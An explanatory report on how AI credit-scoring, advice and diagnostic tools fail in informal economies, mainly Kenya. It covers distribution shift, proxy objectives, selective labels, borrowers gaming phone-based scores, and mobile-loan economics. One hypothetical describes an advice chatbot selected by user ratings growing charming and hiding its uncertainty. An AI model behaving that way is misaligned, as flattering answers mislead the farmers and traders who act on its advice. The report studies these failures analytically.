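# Field failures of AI advice, credit and health tools in informal economies

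## What these tools do, and three ways they can fail in use

Lenders, governments, clinics and charities in poorer countries use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or guide decisions about people who have no payslips, bank records or medical files. The software may set the size of a loan, answer a farmer's question about a sick crop, or read a photograph of an eye. Most of these people belong to the informal economy, meaning work and trade outside payroll, tax and company registers, such as hawking, day labour and smallholder farming.

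The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for employment, put 57.9 per cent of the world's workers in informal employment in 2025, barely changed from 57.4 per cent in 2015, and projects the same share for 2026, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*. In sub-Saharan Africa the share is 87.6 per cent. The ILO expects the worldwide total to reach about 2.1 billion people this year, as Lennon reports in *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply* (2026). *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026), a study of nine months among Nairobi's credit scorers, describes a public talk in which a senior official in Kenya's small-business ministry said the country had almost 17 million informal workers and 3.5 million people in formal jobs.

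### Scores, advice and diagnosis without records

A payslip is useful to a lender because an employer vouches for the borrower's income. A hawker's takings change from day to day, and no employer records them. Loan histories are also incomplete. Credit reference bureaus, companies that collect and sell loan repayment records, cover only 40 per cent of Kenya's micro, small and medium-sized firms, according to a draft report for the World Bank that Mwesigwa and colleagues cite.

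Verified outcomes are even scarcer. Developers train predictive models on past cases with known outcomes, but a new lender has no past loans. A clinic that sends a patient home often never finds out whether the diagnosis was right. Few smallholders can say what they would have harvested without the advice.

So developers use alternative data, such as phone messages, airtime purchases and mobile-money transfers, in place of a loan history, or they use data from another place. One team launched a phone-based loan product in an East African country that had no suitable training data by using data from a neighbouring country. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text to answer questions in ordinary language, rely even more on data from elsewhere, because little of their training text comes from the users' own market or field.

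The tools come in three kinds. A score is a number that an institution uses to set a person's or household's loan limit or premium, or to turn them down. Advice goes straight to a shopkeeper or farmer, usually through a chatbot, and the user decides whether to follow it. Diagnosis includes software that reads images of eyes, lungs or leaves, as well as decision support for health workers, who make the final decision. The three kinds differ most in who can catch a mistake. A nurse can overrule a bad suggestion, at least in principle, and a farmer can ignore one, but a person with a low credit score usually sees only the refusal.

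### Distribution shift

Write x for what the system takes in about a case (a phone record, a photograph) and y for the outcome it has to predict (repaid or not, diseased or healthy). The training data follow some joint distribution P(x, y), which factors into two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. The difference can be in P(x), how common each kind of input is, or in P(y|x), how likely each outcome is given the input. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses the standard names, which are covariate shift when only P(x) changes and concept shift when only P(y|x) changes.

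- P(x) changes: a lender trains a score on salaried people in the capital, then offers loans to farmers, whose phone records look different.
- P(y|x) changes: frequent airtime purchases go with repayment until borrowers hear that such purchases raise their limit, after which the same record goes with less repayment.

The first kind does damage even though the true relation between inputs and outcome has stayed the same, because a model only approximates that relation. The approximation is good where the model had many training examples, but for the farmers it has to extrapolate from those examples.

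Most real shifts probably change both P(x) and P(y|x). *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) calls these joint shifts and describes them as the most complex and realistic category, hard to diagnose and hard to fix with any single method. Anyone with the incoming inputs can check whether P(x) has changed, but detecting a change in P(y|x) also requires new outcome data, which are the records most often missing in informal economies.

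### Proxy objectives and Goodhart's law

Even where the data match, the model may have the wrong target. A proxy objective is a measurable target, such as repayment or user satisfaction, that stands in for the real goal. A well-known example in health care is using the cost of a patient's care to estimate how much care the patient needs, which *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* lists among labels derived from proxy variables. Where people pay in cash or go without care, a very ill person can cost the health system almost nothing, so cost can understate that person's need.

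A proxy can also start out good but stop being a good measure once it becomes a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts how the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control, and how the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern generalized the point.

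This failure can happen without anyone being dishonest. Suppose a company uses user ratings to choose among versions of an advice chatbot. At first the versions differ a lot in quality and users rate the better ones higher, so choosing by rating improves the advice. Later the remaining versions are about equally sound and their ratings differ mainly because of tone, so the company is now selecting for charm. This extra selection is useless if charm doesn't reduce accuracy, but each round makes the advice worse if the charming versions also leave out how uncertain the advice is.

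El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these two outcomes the weak and the strong form of the law. They study how the correlation between goal and measure changes as somebody pushes the measure ever higher. The result depends on the discrepancy between the two, and the law is more likely to hold when that discrepancy has a long tail, meaning that very large discrepancies are more common. The correlation does not always decay. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), which writes the goal as G = M + ξ (the measure plus the discrepancy), also defines a case in which the measure stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum. Checking whether a given proxy stays informative requires some measurement of the goal itself.

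The other route is gaming, which Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. In Kenya, 1,557 smartphone owners installed an app that mimicked a digital lender's. In some weeks the app paid for a single behaviour, such as a few shillings for each text message sent. People sent roughly 24 more texts a week for each additional cent offered per text. Incoming calls were harder to manipulate because they depend on other people. In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, say, high earners. When the researchers disclosed the decision rule, the predictive performance of standard models fell by 23 per cent on average, compared with about 8 per cent for models built to account for how easily people can change each behaviour.

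The experiment is good evidence that people game such rules, but weaker evidence of how much a lender would lose. Financial regulations kept the team from making loans, so the app predicted traits such as income and overall phone activity rather than repayment. The phone data explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in income to begin with. The newest version of the work is titled *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

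Björkegren and colleagues point out that gaming also causes distribution shift, because the rule itself changes P(y|x) once people act on it. Companies usually defend against gaming by keeping the rule secret and retraining the model from time to time. But secrecy prevents an applicant from learning what counted against her, so she can't point out if it was wrong.

### Feedback channels and selective labels

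A feedback channel is any way for someone who can correct the system to learn of an error. It may be a complaints line, a nurse who reports odd suggestions, a follow-up visit, or repayment data. These channels often fail because nobody recognizes the error. A farmer whose maize fails three months after they follow a chatbot's advice cannot easily tell whether the advice, the weather, the seed or the soil was to blame.

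Developers seldom test whether a model's answer helps the user to check it, for instance by showing its sources or its uncertainty. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) audited 16 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found that none of them scored this.

Lending has a gap in feedback that no complaints line would close. Take a lender with 1,000 applicants. Its score approves 600 and refuses 400. Of the 600, 540 repay, so the lender sees a repayment rate of 90 per cent and concludes that the score works. But it never learns how many of the 400 would have repaid. Here are three possibilities, all consistent with the same books:

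| Refused applicants who would have repaid | Share of refusals that were mistakes | Right decisions, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 900 |
| 200 | 50% | 740 |
| 360 | 90% | 580 |

In the last row, the refused applicants would have repaid at the same 90 per cent rate as the approved ones. The score therefore did no better than choosing borrowers at random, but the lender could not tell this from its accounts.

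The selective labels problem arises when outcomes are recorded only for the people a system approved, so wrong refusals go undetected. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes the problem to the fact that the data for evaluating a decision system come from the decisions already in force. The problem also affects health tools. If a clinic sends only the patients a tool flags for a laboratory test, it will find the tool's false alarms but not the cases it missed.

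The problem also gets worse over time, because lenders train the next model on the borrowers the last one approved. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that a model trained this way performs worse on the whole population of borrowers. If the first model rejects a group, its members never enter the data that could show they repay loans.

The common remedy is reject inference, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as filling in the missing outcomes by reweighting or extrapolating from the known ones. This works to the extent that refused applicants behave like approved ones with similar records, which is in doubt. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) takes the sounder approach of looking at how refused applicants handled their other loans, but this requires a credit report, which people in the informal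 economy often don't have.

A lender can always estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid by lending to a random sample of them and accepting the losses. Suppose it lends to 40 of the 400 refused applicants, of whom 20 repay and 20 default. Then about 200 of the 400 would have repaid, with a margin of error from roughly 140 to 260.

### Misalignment in use

Deployment-time misalignment is a gap between a system's effects in use and the purpose it was deployed for, even if the model performs as trained. Distribution shift and proxy objectives can cause this gap, and it persists without a feedback channel.

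Some researchers use the word misalignment more narrowly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats the sources of misalignment as properties of the AI system itself, and classifies failures that depend on the setting separately, for example as mistakes or structural risks. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) uses the wider sense, and warns that a system whose own faults have been reduced to an acceptable level can still produce misalignment incidents in a context that does not suit it. The wider sense does not imply that a model has aims of its own.

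Vishwarupe and colleagues make a good argument for looking beyond the model. They write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the prompts, tools and screens around it, and C is the context, including the users and whoever supervises. They imagine two clinics that ask the same model the same question about a drug interaction. In one, the model answers immediately, while in the other, the software makes it first ask about history, current medication and allergies. Testing the model alone would not reveal this difference, although the second setup is plainly safer for patients.

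Deployment-time misalignment differs from bad prediction in that a model can have it and still do very well when tested against its own target. Bad prediction shows up in such a test. A Nairobi startup, for example, built its first score on the assumption that people with large cash flows repay, and recalls that only about 20 per cent of its lending was repaid. A misaligned score, by contrast, might rank defaulters below repayers perfectly and still steer people into loans that leave them poorer. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which an AI system succeeds at its assigned objective but the outcome is socially undesirable.

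Real cases can mix the two. Kenya's formula for health-insurance contributions predicts household income from 43 variables, according to Lighthouse Reports. The Elephant's *Hiding behind AI* (2026) reports that the formula overcharges the poorest and undercharges the wealthiest, though the government calls it fair and objective. These overcharges and undercharges are prediction errors, but an average error rate would not show which households they affect.

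### Grades of evidence

It is much easier to tell that a tool failed than how it affected people. The evidence falls into four grades.

Measured harm means someone compared people's situation with a sound benchmark and found them worse off. The benchmark may be a record of what a household should have paid, or a control group in a randomized trial, which assigns people or sites to a tool by chance.

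"No measured benefit" means that a proper comparison found no difference beyond what chance could explain. This is weaker than finding that the tool has no effect. If a trial's margin of error runs from three fewer complications per hundred patients to three more, the tool may be slightly helping or slightly harming patients.

A failure at an intermediate step is an error that occurs between the software and the outcome, such as a wrong answer, an unreadable photograph or a warning that staff dismissed. These failures often explain a disappointing result, but they do not show that a patient or borrower was harmed, because a nurse, for example, may have caught the error.

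The last grade, outcomes not measured, is common. *Artificial intelligence in surgical care within low-income and middle-income countries* reviewed 475 studies and found that most used existing records and tested their models only on data from the same source. High accuracy in such tests supports only a claim about the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that a claim about alignment should go no higher than the level at which the evidence was collected, and the same rule suits claims of failure.

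The documented cases are also too skewed a sample to show how often these tools fail. They come disproportionately from Kenya, which Mwesigwa and colleagues describe as a kind of testing ground for new financial and algorithmic arrangements. But *Between the hype and harm*, a review of health AI research on sub-Saharan Africa, found the evidence concentrated in South Africa and Nigeria, with little from Central Africa. Projects that allowed outside study are also overrepresented, while many lenders keep their algorithms as trade secrets. An organization that agrees to a randomized trial is probably more careful than one that refuses, which would make the known cases look better than the rest. Journalists look for scandals, which has the opposite effect.

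## Credit scores built from phone data in Nairobi

Lenders seldom let outsiders watch them build a credit score. Between February and November 2025, Daniel Mwesigwa, a Ugandan researcher and former technology journalist, had partial access to four Nairobi startups and to some of the banks they were courting. Mwesigwa and colleagues draw on 32 interviews with 30 people and on 11 industry events, and give every firm a made-up name. The largest startup, "Moonshot", has 10 to 20 staff, sells risk scores to lenders and runs an app that connects people to digital loans. This kind of evidence is good for understanding how and why people build a score, but weaker on numbers, since most of the default rates come from interviewees' recollections. It also includes little from borrowers.

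Kenya's phone-based scoring began with M-Shwari, a savings and loan product that the phone company Safaricom launched with a bank in 2012. It scored borrowers on their call records and airtime purchases. Safaricom also runs M-Pesa, the country's dominant mobile-money service, and controls more than 95 per cent of the telecoms and financial-technology data. Later lenders, such as Tala in 2014 and Branch in 2015, worked outside Safaricom's system and used data from the borrower's own phone. By 2025, 32 per cent of Kenyan adults were borrowing from mobile-money providers.

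### From text messages to a score

M-Pesa and the banks text customers after every transaction. A loan app with permission to read those messages can rebuild much of a person's account statement without Safaricom's help. Practitioners call this SMS scraping, and many of those interviewed consider it their best data source, though a product lead at one bank conceded that the rebuilt record is not fully accurate. One startup, Moonshot, has collected over 500 million data points from users' devices. The chief executive of another said her firm could produce a customer profile in 20 minutes, covering what the person can afford, which loans they have, whether they gamble and where they eat. Applicants grant permission, but Mwesigwa and colleagues conclude that companies use the data for much more than they first collected it for.

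A text message rarely shows what a payment was for, so someone has to sort the transactions. Moonshot's data scientist spent four hours reading them one by one. Another interviewee's team labelled 50,000 messages for a Silicon Valley startup that wanted to enter Kenya. The startup's list of labels included times, names, amounts and utilities, and the Kenyan team suggested adding sports betting and food. Without the betting label, the model would have treated a payment to a bookmaker like any other expense.

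A bank launching a digital loan has no past loans of its own to learn from, so it tends to start with an expert scorecard. Experienced credit officers choose characteristics and give points for each, perhaps 20 for buying airtime steadily and minus 15 for betting. A data scientist who worked on some of the first Kenyan scores called this "expert guesswork". The lender uses the scorecard to choose borrowers, and their repayments become its first training data. Because those data include only people who were given loans, the selective labels problem is there from the start.

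Once repayments come in, the team turns the transactions into features, which are the individual measurements that a model uses: income last month, income the month before, the share of spending that goes on betting. It is easy to produce hundreds of these. The final model usually keeps fewer than 20, and Moonshot's data scientist dismissed companies that boast of thousands as performing a "PR exercise". One large bank sorts the values of each feature into bins and then fits a logistic regression, which adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a probability of default:

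p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The bins are useful because they let the weights rise and then fall, so a very high income can get a worse score than a middling one if that is how borrowers behave.

Lenders need at least two kinds of model. An application model scores people who have never borrowed from the lender, while a behavioural model scores existing customers on how they handled earlier loans. Moonshot had at least 15 models, most of them behavioural, and one large bank had at least 25. The application model has the least data to work with, and it is the first to score a hawker with no credit history.

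### Moonshot's first model

The startup Moonshot lent on its first score, with only about 20 per cent repaid. Its data scientist remembers a very simple first application model that used the total money flowing through a person's accounts over six months and something like how much the outflows varied. The team was sure that a person who moved 1.5 million Kenyan shillings would repay a first loan of 500.

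He says people with large cash flows repaid poorly because they don't much mind the small penalties on a small loan. They borrow from five or six lenders at once, decide whom to pay first, and pay the rest when they feel like it. Cash flow was a proxy for the ability to repay, but almost everyone in this group could repay a loan of 500 shillings, so repayment depended on whether they bothered.

This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. If the model approved mainly people with high cash flows, Moonshot had no comparable loans to people with low cash flows, who might have repaid an unfamiliar new lender just as badly. The data scientist later concluded, more modestly, that high income is often not the most predictive feature.

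Moonshot turned to surveys and focus groups to understand borrowers better, and it now varies the loan amount instead of sorting applicants into those who will default and those who won't. If two applicants both seem able to repay 20,000 shillings, the one with the more worrying record starts with a smaller limit and can work up to the full sum. Other lenders do the same, with limits that start as low as about 80 US cents. This reduces the selective labels problem, because a lender that would once have refused a doubtful applicant now sees whether he repays a small loan. It is less clear how much the lender learns, since a person who repays 100 shillings may still not repay 20,000.

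### Borrowing another country's data

A lender without past loans can start with data from another country instead of guessing. Skyler Speakman of IBM Research Africa and colleagues, whose work Mwesigwa and colleagues cite, launched a loan product using data from another East African country where digital lending was already well developed.

If the two countries differ only in P(x), the mix of phone records, the standard correction is to reweight the old data. Each old borrower counts in proportion to

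w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

so that records which are more common in the new country count for more. Suppose that 80 per cent of borrowers in the old country buy airtime often and default 10 per cent of the time, while the other 20 per cent buy it rarely and default 30 per cent of the time. The overall default rate is 14 per cent. If only 40 per cent of borrowers in the new country buy airtime often, the lender should expect 22 per cent.

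But Speakman's *Three Population Covariate Shift for Mobile Phone-based Credit Scoring* points out that a lender entering a new market can't compute these weights. It has no borrowers there yet, so it has neither repayment records nor borrowers' phone records. A phone company may be able to supply its subscribers' records, but the subscribers who apply for loans are not a random sample. If 40 per cent of subscribers buy airtime often but only 20 per cent of the eventual borrowers do, the default rate will be 26 per cent, even though each type of person behaves exactly as in the old country.

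Reweighting also assumes that borrowers with the same phone record are equally likely to repay in both markets. This assumption could fail if the markets differ in their penalties for default or in the number of competing lenders, and the lender would find out from its losses. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) states that a method that predicted microloan repayment from call records in a Latin American sample is directly portable to East Africa. The procedure for turning call records into features probably is portable, but the weights on those features may not be, and only loans in the new market can test them.

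### Recycled SIM cards, shared phones and drift

Most digital lenders identify a borrower by phone number. When a number has been inactive long enough, the phone company can sell it to somebody else. An engineering manager at a large phone company described numbers that have had six or seven holders, most of whom had used a digital loan, and said lenders often don't keep track of the changes. The new holder can then inherit an earlier holder's debt, and sometimes their blacklisting at a credit reference bureau.

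Better modelling would not solve this, because even a score that correctly reflects the record would describe a previous holder of the number. A lender would have to check when the current holder registered the number and ignore everything earlier. Kenya has required SIM registration since 2013, so these dates ought to exist, but an interviewee who had worked for a large phone company said that Safaricom has no single authoritative source of customer data.

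Shared phones can make several honest borrowers look like one fraudster. Moonshot gives each handset an identifier and flags it if, for example, it has been used for 20 loan applications in 10 days with four different phone numbers. Lenders have good reason to watch for this. Björkegren and colleagues recount a news report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's approval rules, then took $30,000 in one day and vanished. But four relatives who share a handset, each with their own SIM card, would fit the same pattern if each applied for five loans in that time. Phone sharing is common in rural areas and among poorer people in the cities, whom these lenders say they want to include. Nobody has counted how many such households the fraud checks turn away, so the harm from this flaw in the rule is unknown.

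Phone sharing can also make a credit score less precise without anyone noticing. Björkegren and Grissen (2017) note in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Loan Repayment* that people who share a phone account get a single score. They add that this score may still be informative, because a person's choice of whom to share with may help predict repayment. Other people keep accounts with several networks to get cheaper calls within each, so each account holds only part of their record.

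The third fault is drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as borrowers change their behaviour. One large bank updates its behavioural models every month. Moonshot updates less often, and its data scientist trusts the firm's basic assumptions about borrower psychology more. Frequent updates help most with short loans, such as seven-day ones, because the lender soon knows who has repaid. A model for one-year loans is always trained on data from people who borrowed at least a year ago, however often the bank retrains it.

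### Gini coefficients and default rates

Data scientists judge these models mainly by the Gini coefficient. (Economists use a measure of the same name for inequality of income.) To get it, take one person at random from those who repaid and one from those who defaulted. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that the score ranks the repayer higher, with ties counting as half. The curve in question plots the share of repayers a lender would approve against the share of defaulters it would approve, as it moves its cut-off. A score that ranks at random has an AUC of 0.5. The formula

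Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

rescales this so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect separation. A Gini of 0.80 therefore means an AUC of 0.90: the repayer comes out ahead in 90 per cent of pairs.

A data scientist at a large bank expects a Gini of about 0.6 from a good behavioural model and at least 0.3 from a decent application model. A product manager at a bank told the ethnographers that he had seen scorecards with a Gini of 0.80 to 0.85, yet 15 to 30 per cent of loans defaulted when the bank used them to lend. Mwesigwa and colleagues infer that with a Gini that high, 3 to 6 per cent of loans should typically default, and that the real Gini was probably no higher than about 0.25.

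This inference doesn't hold because the Gini measures only how well a score ranks people. How many of them default also depends on the base rate (the share of applicants who would default if they all got loans) and the cut-off (how far down the ranking the lender goes).

A score with only two bands, high and low, is enough to show this. Suppose 90 per cent of the people who would repay land in the high band, as do 10 per cent of those who would default. In pairs of one repayer and one defaulter, the repayer ranks higher in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of pairs, and 18 per cent are ties. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90 and the Gini is 0.80.

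Now take 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 would default. The high band contains 720 repayers and 20 defaulters, so a lender that approves only this band has a default rate of 20/740, or 2.7 per cent. The low band contains 80 repayers and 180 defaulters. If the lender also approves a random half of them, its default rate rises to 110/870, or 12.6 per cent. The same sums for other base rates give:

| Applicants who would default | Defaults if the lender approves the high band only | High band and half of the low band | Everyone |
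|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.0% | 10% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 12.6% | 20% |
| 30% | 4.5% | 19.9% | 30% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 36.7% | 50% |

The Gini among applicants is 0.80 in every cell, but default rates are 3 to 6 per cent in some cells and 15 to 30 per cent in others. A bank eager to grow could have got the manager's figures even if the score ranked people as well as its developers said.

He may still be right to be suspicious. A Gini of 0.80 is far above what the other bank's data scientist expects for new customers. The developers may have tested the model on the same loans they used to build it, or on long-standing customers, who are easier to predict. The natural check is to recompute the Gini on the loans the bank went on to make, but this can also mislead. In the two-band example, if a lender approves only the high band, all its borrowers have the same score, so the Gini among them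 is 0 even though the score was very effective at screening out defaulters. To measure the ranking fairly, the lender would also have to lend to some people in the low band.

The overall default rate of a loan book is also a poor measure of how well the application model judges new borrowers. The same manager says that between 20 and 30 per cent of new mass-market borrowers default, and that banks use good customers to make up for the bad ones. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 loans to new borrowers, of which 25 per cent default, and 3,000 to repeat customers, of which 5 per cent default. Its overall rate is 10 per cent. That rate will keep falling as repeat customers accumulate, even if the bank gets no better at judging new ones.

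Claims made at product launches are even harder to interpret. When Moonshot presented a new score that combined credit bureau records with its own phone data, its technology chief said it was 80 per cent better at telling good borrowers from bad than three competing scores, which he didn't name. If the measure was the Gini, an 80 per cent improvement would mean 0.54 against a rival with 0.30, but only 0.18 against a rival with 0.10.

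### When borrowers try to please the score

Moonshot's data scientist worries about borrowers who "game" the system to move up from one credit limit to the next. At one large bank, staff found that customers could raise their limits by using their accounts more, so the bank capped this effect. It now takes 85 per cent of the final score from the credit bureau and 15 per cent from its own model.

Some behaviours are much easier to fake than others. Björkegren and colleagues measured these differences in their Kenyan experiment and used them to build scoring rules that should still work when people know them. Staff from their partner, the Busara Center, a behavioural research organization in Nairobi, helped participants install an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use. Every Wednesday, each participant could accept a new, randomly assigned challenge. Some challenges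 paid (or sometimes charged) participants for a single behaviour, at a random price. In control weeks, everyone who uploaded their data got the same reward. In the last stage, payment depended on how the app classified people. Some participants knew only the target, while others also saw the formula in plain words and sliders that showed what they would earn for different numbers of calls or texts. Average payouts in this stage were between $3 and $4 a week, close to the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya.

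The model behind the method assumes that each person has a natural level of each behaviour, x₀, and that moving away from it costs effort. The cost of moving to x is ½c(x − x₀)², where c is large for behaviours that are hard to fake. If the rule pays β for each unit, the person gains most by choosing

x = x₀ + β/c

The researchers estimated c at 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls (in US cents per squared action). At these values, an extra cent per text should bring about 29 more texts a week, and an extra cent per call about two more calls. The effect they observed directly was about 24 more texts for each extra cent, but with a standard error of 16, so chance alone could explain it. Across all the behaviours, though, the evidence that people respond to payment is strong (p < 0.001).

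Gaming distorts the ranking because some people are better at it than others, so a high score partly reflects skill at raising scores. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds it twice as easy to shift behaviour as someone at the 10th. If all participants sent 29 extra texts, the order would stay the same and the rule could subtract 29 from each person's count.

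An ordinary model chooses the weights β that best predict the outcome y from natural behaviour. The manipulation-resistant method chooses the weights that will predict best once people have reacted to those same weights:

minimize the average of [y − α − β(x₀ + β/c)]²

Here α is a constant, and in the full version c also varies from person to person. The standard rule for spotting high earners deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, because high earners in the sample sent fewer texts. The resistant rule deducted only 0.107 cents and moved some of the weight to evening texts, which are harder to manipulate. By the formula above, the standard rule would lead a typical participant to send 11 fewer texts a week, and the resistant rule about three fewer. The reward for making calls, which are harder to fake, changed much less, from 0.625 to 0.542 cents.

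The researchers judged the rules by comparing what the app paid each person with what it should have paid, given that person's true characteristics. Disclosing the standard rules raised the typical error by 23 per cent, from $3.78 to $4.64. With public, resistant rules the error was $4.13, which is 9.3 per cent above $3.78; the 2020 version of the work reported about 8 per cent. Under full disclosure, the error was 11 per cent lower with the resistant rules than with the standard ones (p = 0.021).

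That result pools several targets. For income alone, the difference between the two kinds of rule was not statistically significant (p = 0.495). The estimates also vary between versions of the work. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, put the losses from disclosure at 6 per cent for the resistant rules and 17 per cent for the others. Every version favours the resistant rules, but the exact size of their advantage is uncertain.

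Among people who knew only the target, 61 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour went against what the rule rewarded, though most of these changes were too small to distinguish from noise. A secret score may therefore still lead people to put effort into changing their habits without benefiting from it.

Retraining, the other usual defence, worked inconsistently in the team's simulations. In one designed to make manipulation matter a lot, the retrained model never settled. It alternated between high and low weights on the easily faked behaviour, and each time it looked accurate on the previous round's data. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, about four rounds of retraining brought the standard method's performance close to that of the manipulation-resistant method, but further rounds made it worse again.

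The resistant method requires experiments to measure how hard each behaviour is to fake, and a lender might object to the expense. The researchers tried a cheaper way by asking 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to the incentives. The estimates of difficulty implied by these predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured values. In simulation, rules built on the predictions did much better than standard rules for income but almost the same for intelligence.

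A deeper objection is that some "gaming" makes borrowers better able to repay. In the model, behaviour is only a signal, so sending more texts doesn't make anyone richer. But in a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, wanting to qualify for a larger loan was among the five most common reasons for saving money in a mobile account. Someone who saves more to impress a lender also has more money to repay with. A rule that discounted savings because people can change them would discard useful information and discourage a good habit.

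### Alignment in two directions

Mwesigwa and colleagues call this mutual adjustment "alignment". They take the term from the sociologist Joan Fujimura, who studied how cancer researchers made problems "do-able" by fitting together their experiments, their laboratories and the wider social world, rather than from AI safety, where it usually means making a model follow human goals. In the ethnographers' view, data protection law, consent screens and explainable models make scoring acceptable to society in Nairobi, while lenders and officials press borrowers to live in ways that a model can read. They urge people to be "good" debtors, punish default with blacklisting, and treat a shared phone as a warning sign.

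One interviewee, who had built risk models abroad, gave an example of the mismatch that this pressure is meant to remove. He said that Kenyan culture regards having no formal debt as a good thing. A scoring model treats it only as missing evidence, and the simplest way to supply that evidence is to take out a loan.

This complicates any test of whether a score works, because its accuracy can improve at the borrowers' expense. For example, families who learn that sharing a handset gets their applications blocked might buy a second one. The fraud check would then raise fewer false alarms, but only because the families had paid for another phone. In an accuracy test, this would look the same as a better model. Not all such pressure is bad for borrowers, as the example of saving shows, and interviews mostly with lenders can't establish whether borrowers gain or lose overall.

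Some lenders still let a person override the score. Directors and loan officers at savings cooperatives, especially church and community ones, lend to people they know even when a credit bureau has blacklisted them. The phone company's engineering manager blames this for many of the country's bad loans, and he may be partly right. But a loan officer who knows the applicant can also find out that her phone number used to belong to someone else, or that she shares her handset with three relatives, while apps that make small loans automatically have no one to check.

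## Small mobile loans, default and blacklisting in Kenya and Tanzania

M-Shwari customers can apply for a loan from a menu on almost any phone, even a basic one without internet. If the score allows it, the money reaches their M-Pesa account almost at once. Tala and Branch lend through smartphone apps. *Terms and Conditions (Do Not) Apply* (2025), an interview study of 17 Kenyan users, describes typical mobile loans as 100 to 20,000 shillings (about $1 to $200), due in 30 days, with no collateral.

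In practice most loans are near the bottom of that range. MicroSave's *Making Digital Credit Truly Responsible* (2019), a consultancy's study of the Kenyan market, gives totals up to October 2018, from which the average loan follows by division:

| | M-Shwari | Tala | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans made | 83.3 million | 1.8 million | 1.5 million |
| Total lent | $2,080 million | $35 million | $20 million |
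| Average loan | $25 | $19 | $13 |
| Charge per month | 7.5% | 15% | 1–14% |

A charge of 7.5 per cent a month comes to 90 per cent a year, even without compounding. The annual rate overstates the burden on a trader who borrows 1,000 shillings once to buy stock and pays a charge of 75 shillings, but it is a fair measure for the many people who borrow every month. MicroSave found that 62 per cent of borrowers had more than one digital loan, perhaps because the limits are low and the terms are so short that people need a new loan to repay the last one.

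### What follows a missed payment

After 30 days, lenders charged a "roll-over fee" on the unpaid balance, which worked like compound interest. At 7.5 per cent a month, a debt doubles in about ten months, and at 15 per cent it doubles in five. According to the interview study, some people ended up owing almost twice what they had borrowed.

M-Pesa's own overdraft, Fuliza, recovers overdue debts more directly. Once a debt is 30 days old, any money that reaches the account goes towards it before the customer can use the rest. One shopkeeper of 25 keeps two M-Pesa accounts for this reason, and is careful about which number he gives to people sending him money.

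The lender can also report the default to a credit reference bureau. Kenyans call this blacklisting, because a single bad report can shut a person out of banks, cooperatives and other apps, even if the rest of their record is good. To get off the list, the borrower has to repay the debt and then buy a clearance certificate. MicroSave put the certificate's price at $22, about a fifth of an average household's monthly income, and the borrower had to apply in person. About half of the people with overdue digital loans owed less than $10, so the certificate cost them more than twice as much as the debt.

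### How a lender can profit while many borrowers fail

If a lender makes 100 first loans of 1,000 shillings each at a 9 per cent fee and 20 borrowers repay nothing, it lends 100,000 shillings, collects 80 × 1,090 = 87,200, and loses 12,800. Suppose it then lends 1,000 shillings again to each of the 80 who repaid. If they all repay, each round earns 80 × 90 = 7,200 shillings in fees. Two rounds earn 14,400, which leaves the lender 1,600 shillings ahead, before wages and its own borrowing costs.

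More generally, if a share d of first-time borrowers default and the fee is f, the lender needs n rounds of lending in total, where n is the first whole number that satisfies

n ≥ d / ((1 − d) · f)

| First-time borrowers who default | Rounds needed at a 9% fee | Rounds needed at a 15% fee |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1 |
| 20% | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 5 | 3 |
| 50% | 12 | 7 |

Even a lender that loses half of its new customers to default can recover its losses within a year of monthly loans, and faster if it raises the loan limits of those who repay.

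The table understates defaults, since some repeat customers default too. If 5 per cent of them default in each round, the lender in the example needs five repeat rounds to break even. By then 38 of the original 100 people have defaulted. But the lender has made about 462 loans, so its books show a default rate of only 8 per cent.

The Center for Financial Inclusion, a research organization that worked with MicroSave on the Kenyan data, describes the first round as "experimental lending". The repayments serve as training data, so the 12,800 shillings are in effect what the lender pays for it. The lending also leaves the 20 defaulters with a bad credit record, and they get nothing from the better model.

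The Center's main objection is that these models learn from data on willingness to repay, when the lender ought to know about ability to repay. A client who skips meals or borrows from another app to pay on time counts as a success, just like one who could easily afford the loan. Repayment is then a proxy objective, and repayment rates can stay high while borrowers' finances get worse. The argument is sound as a criticism of the model, but the Center had no measurements of how many on-time payers were in that position.

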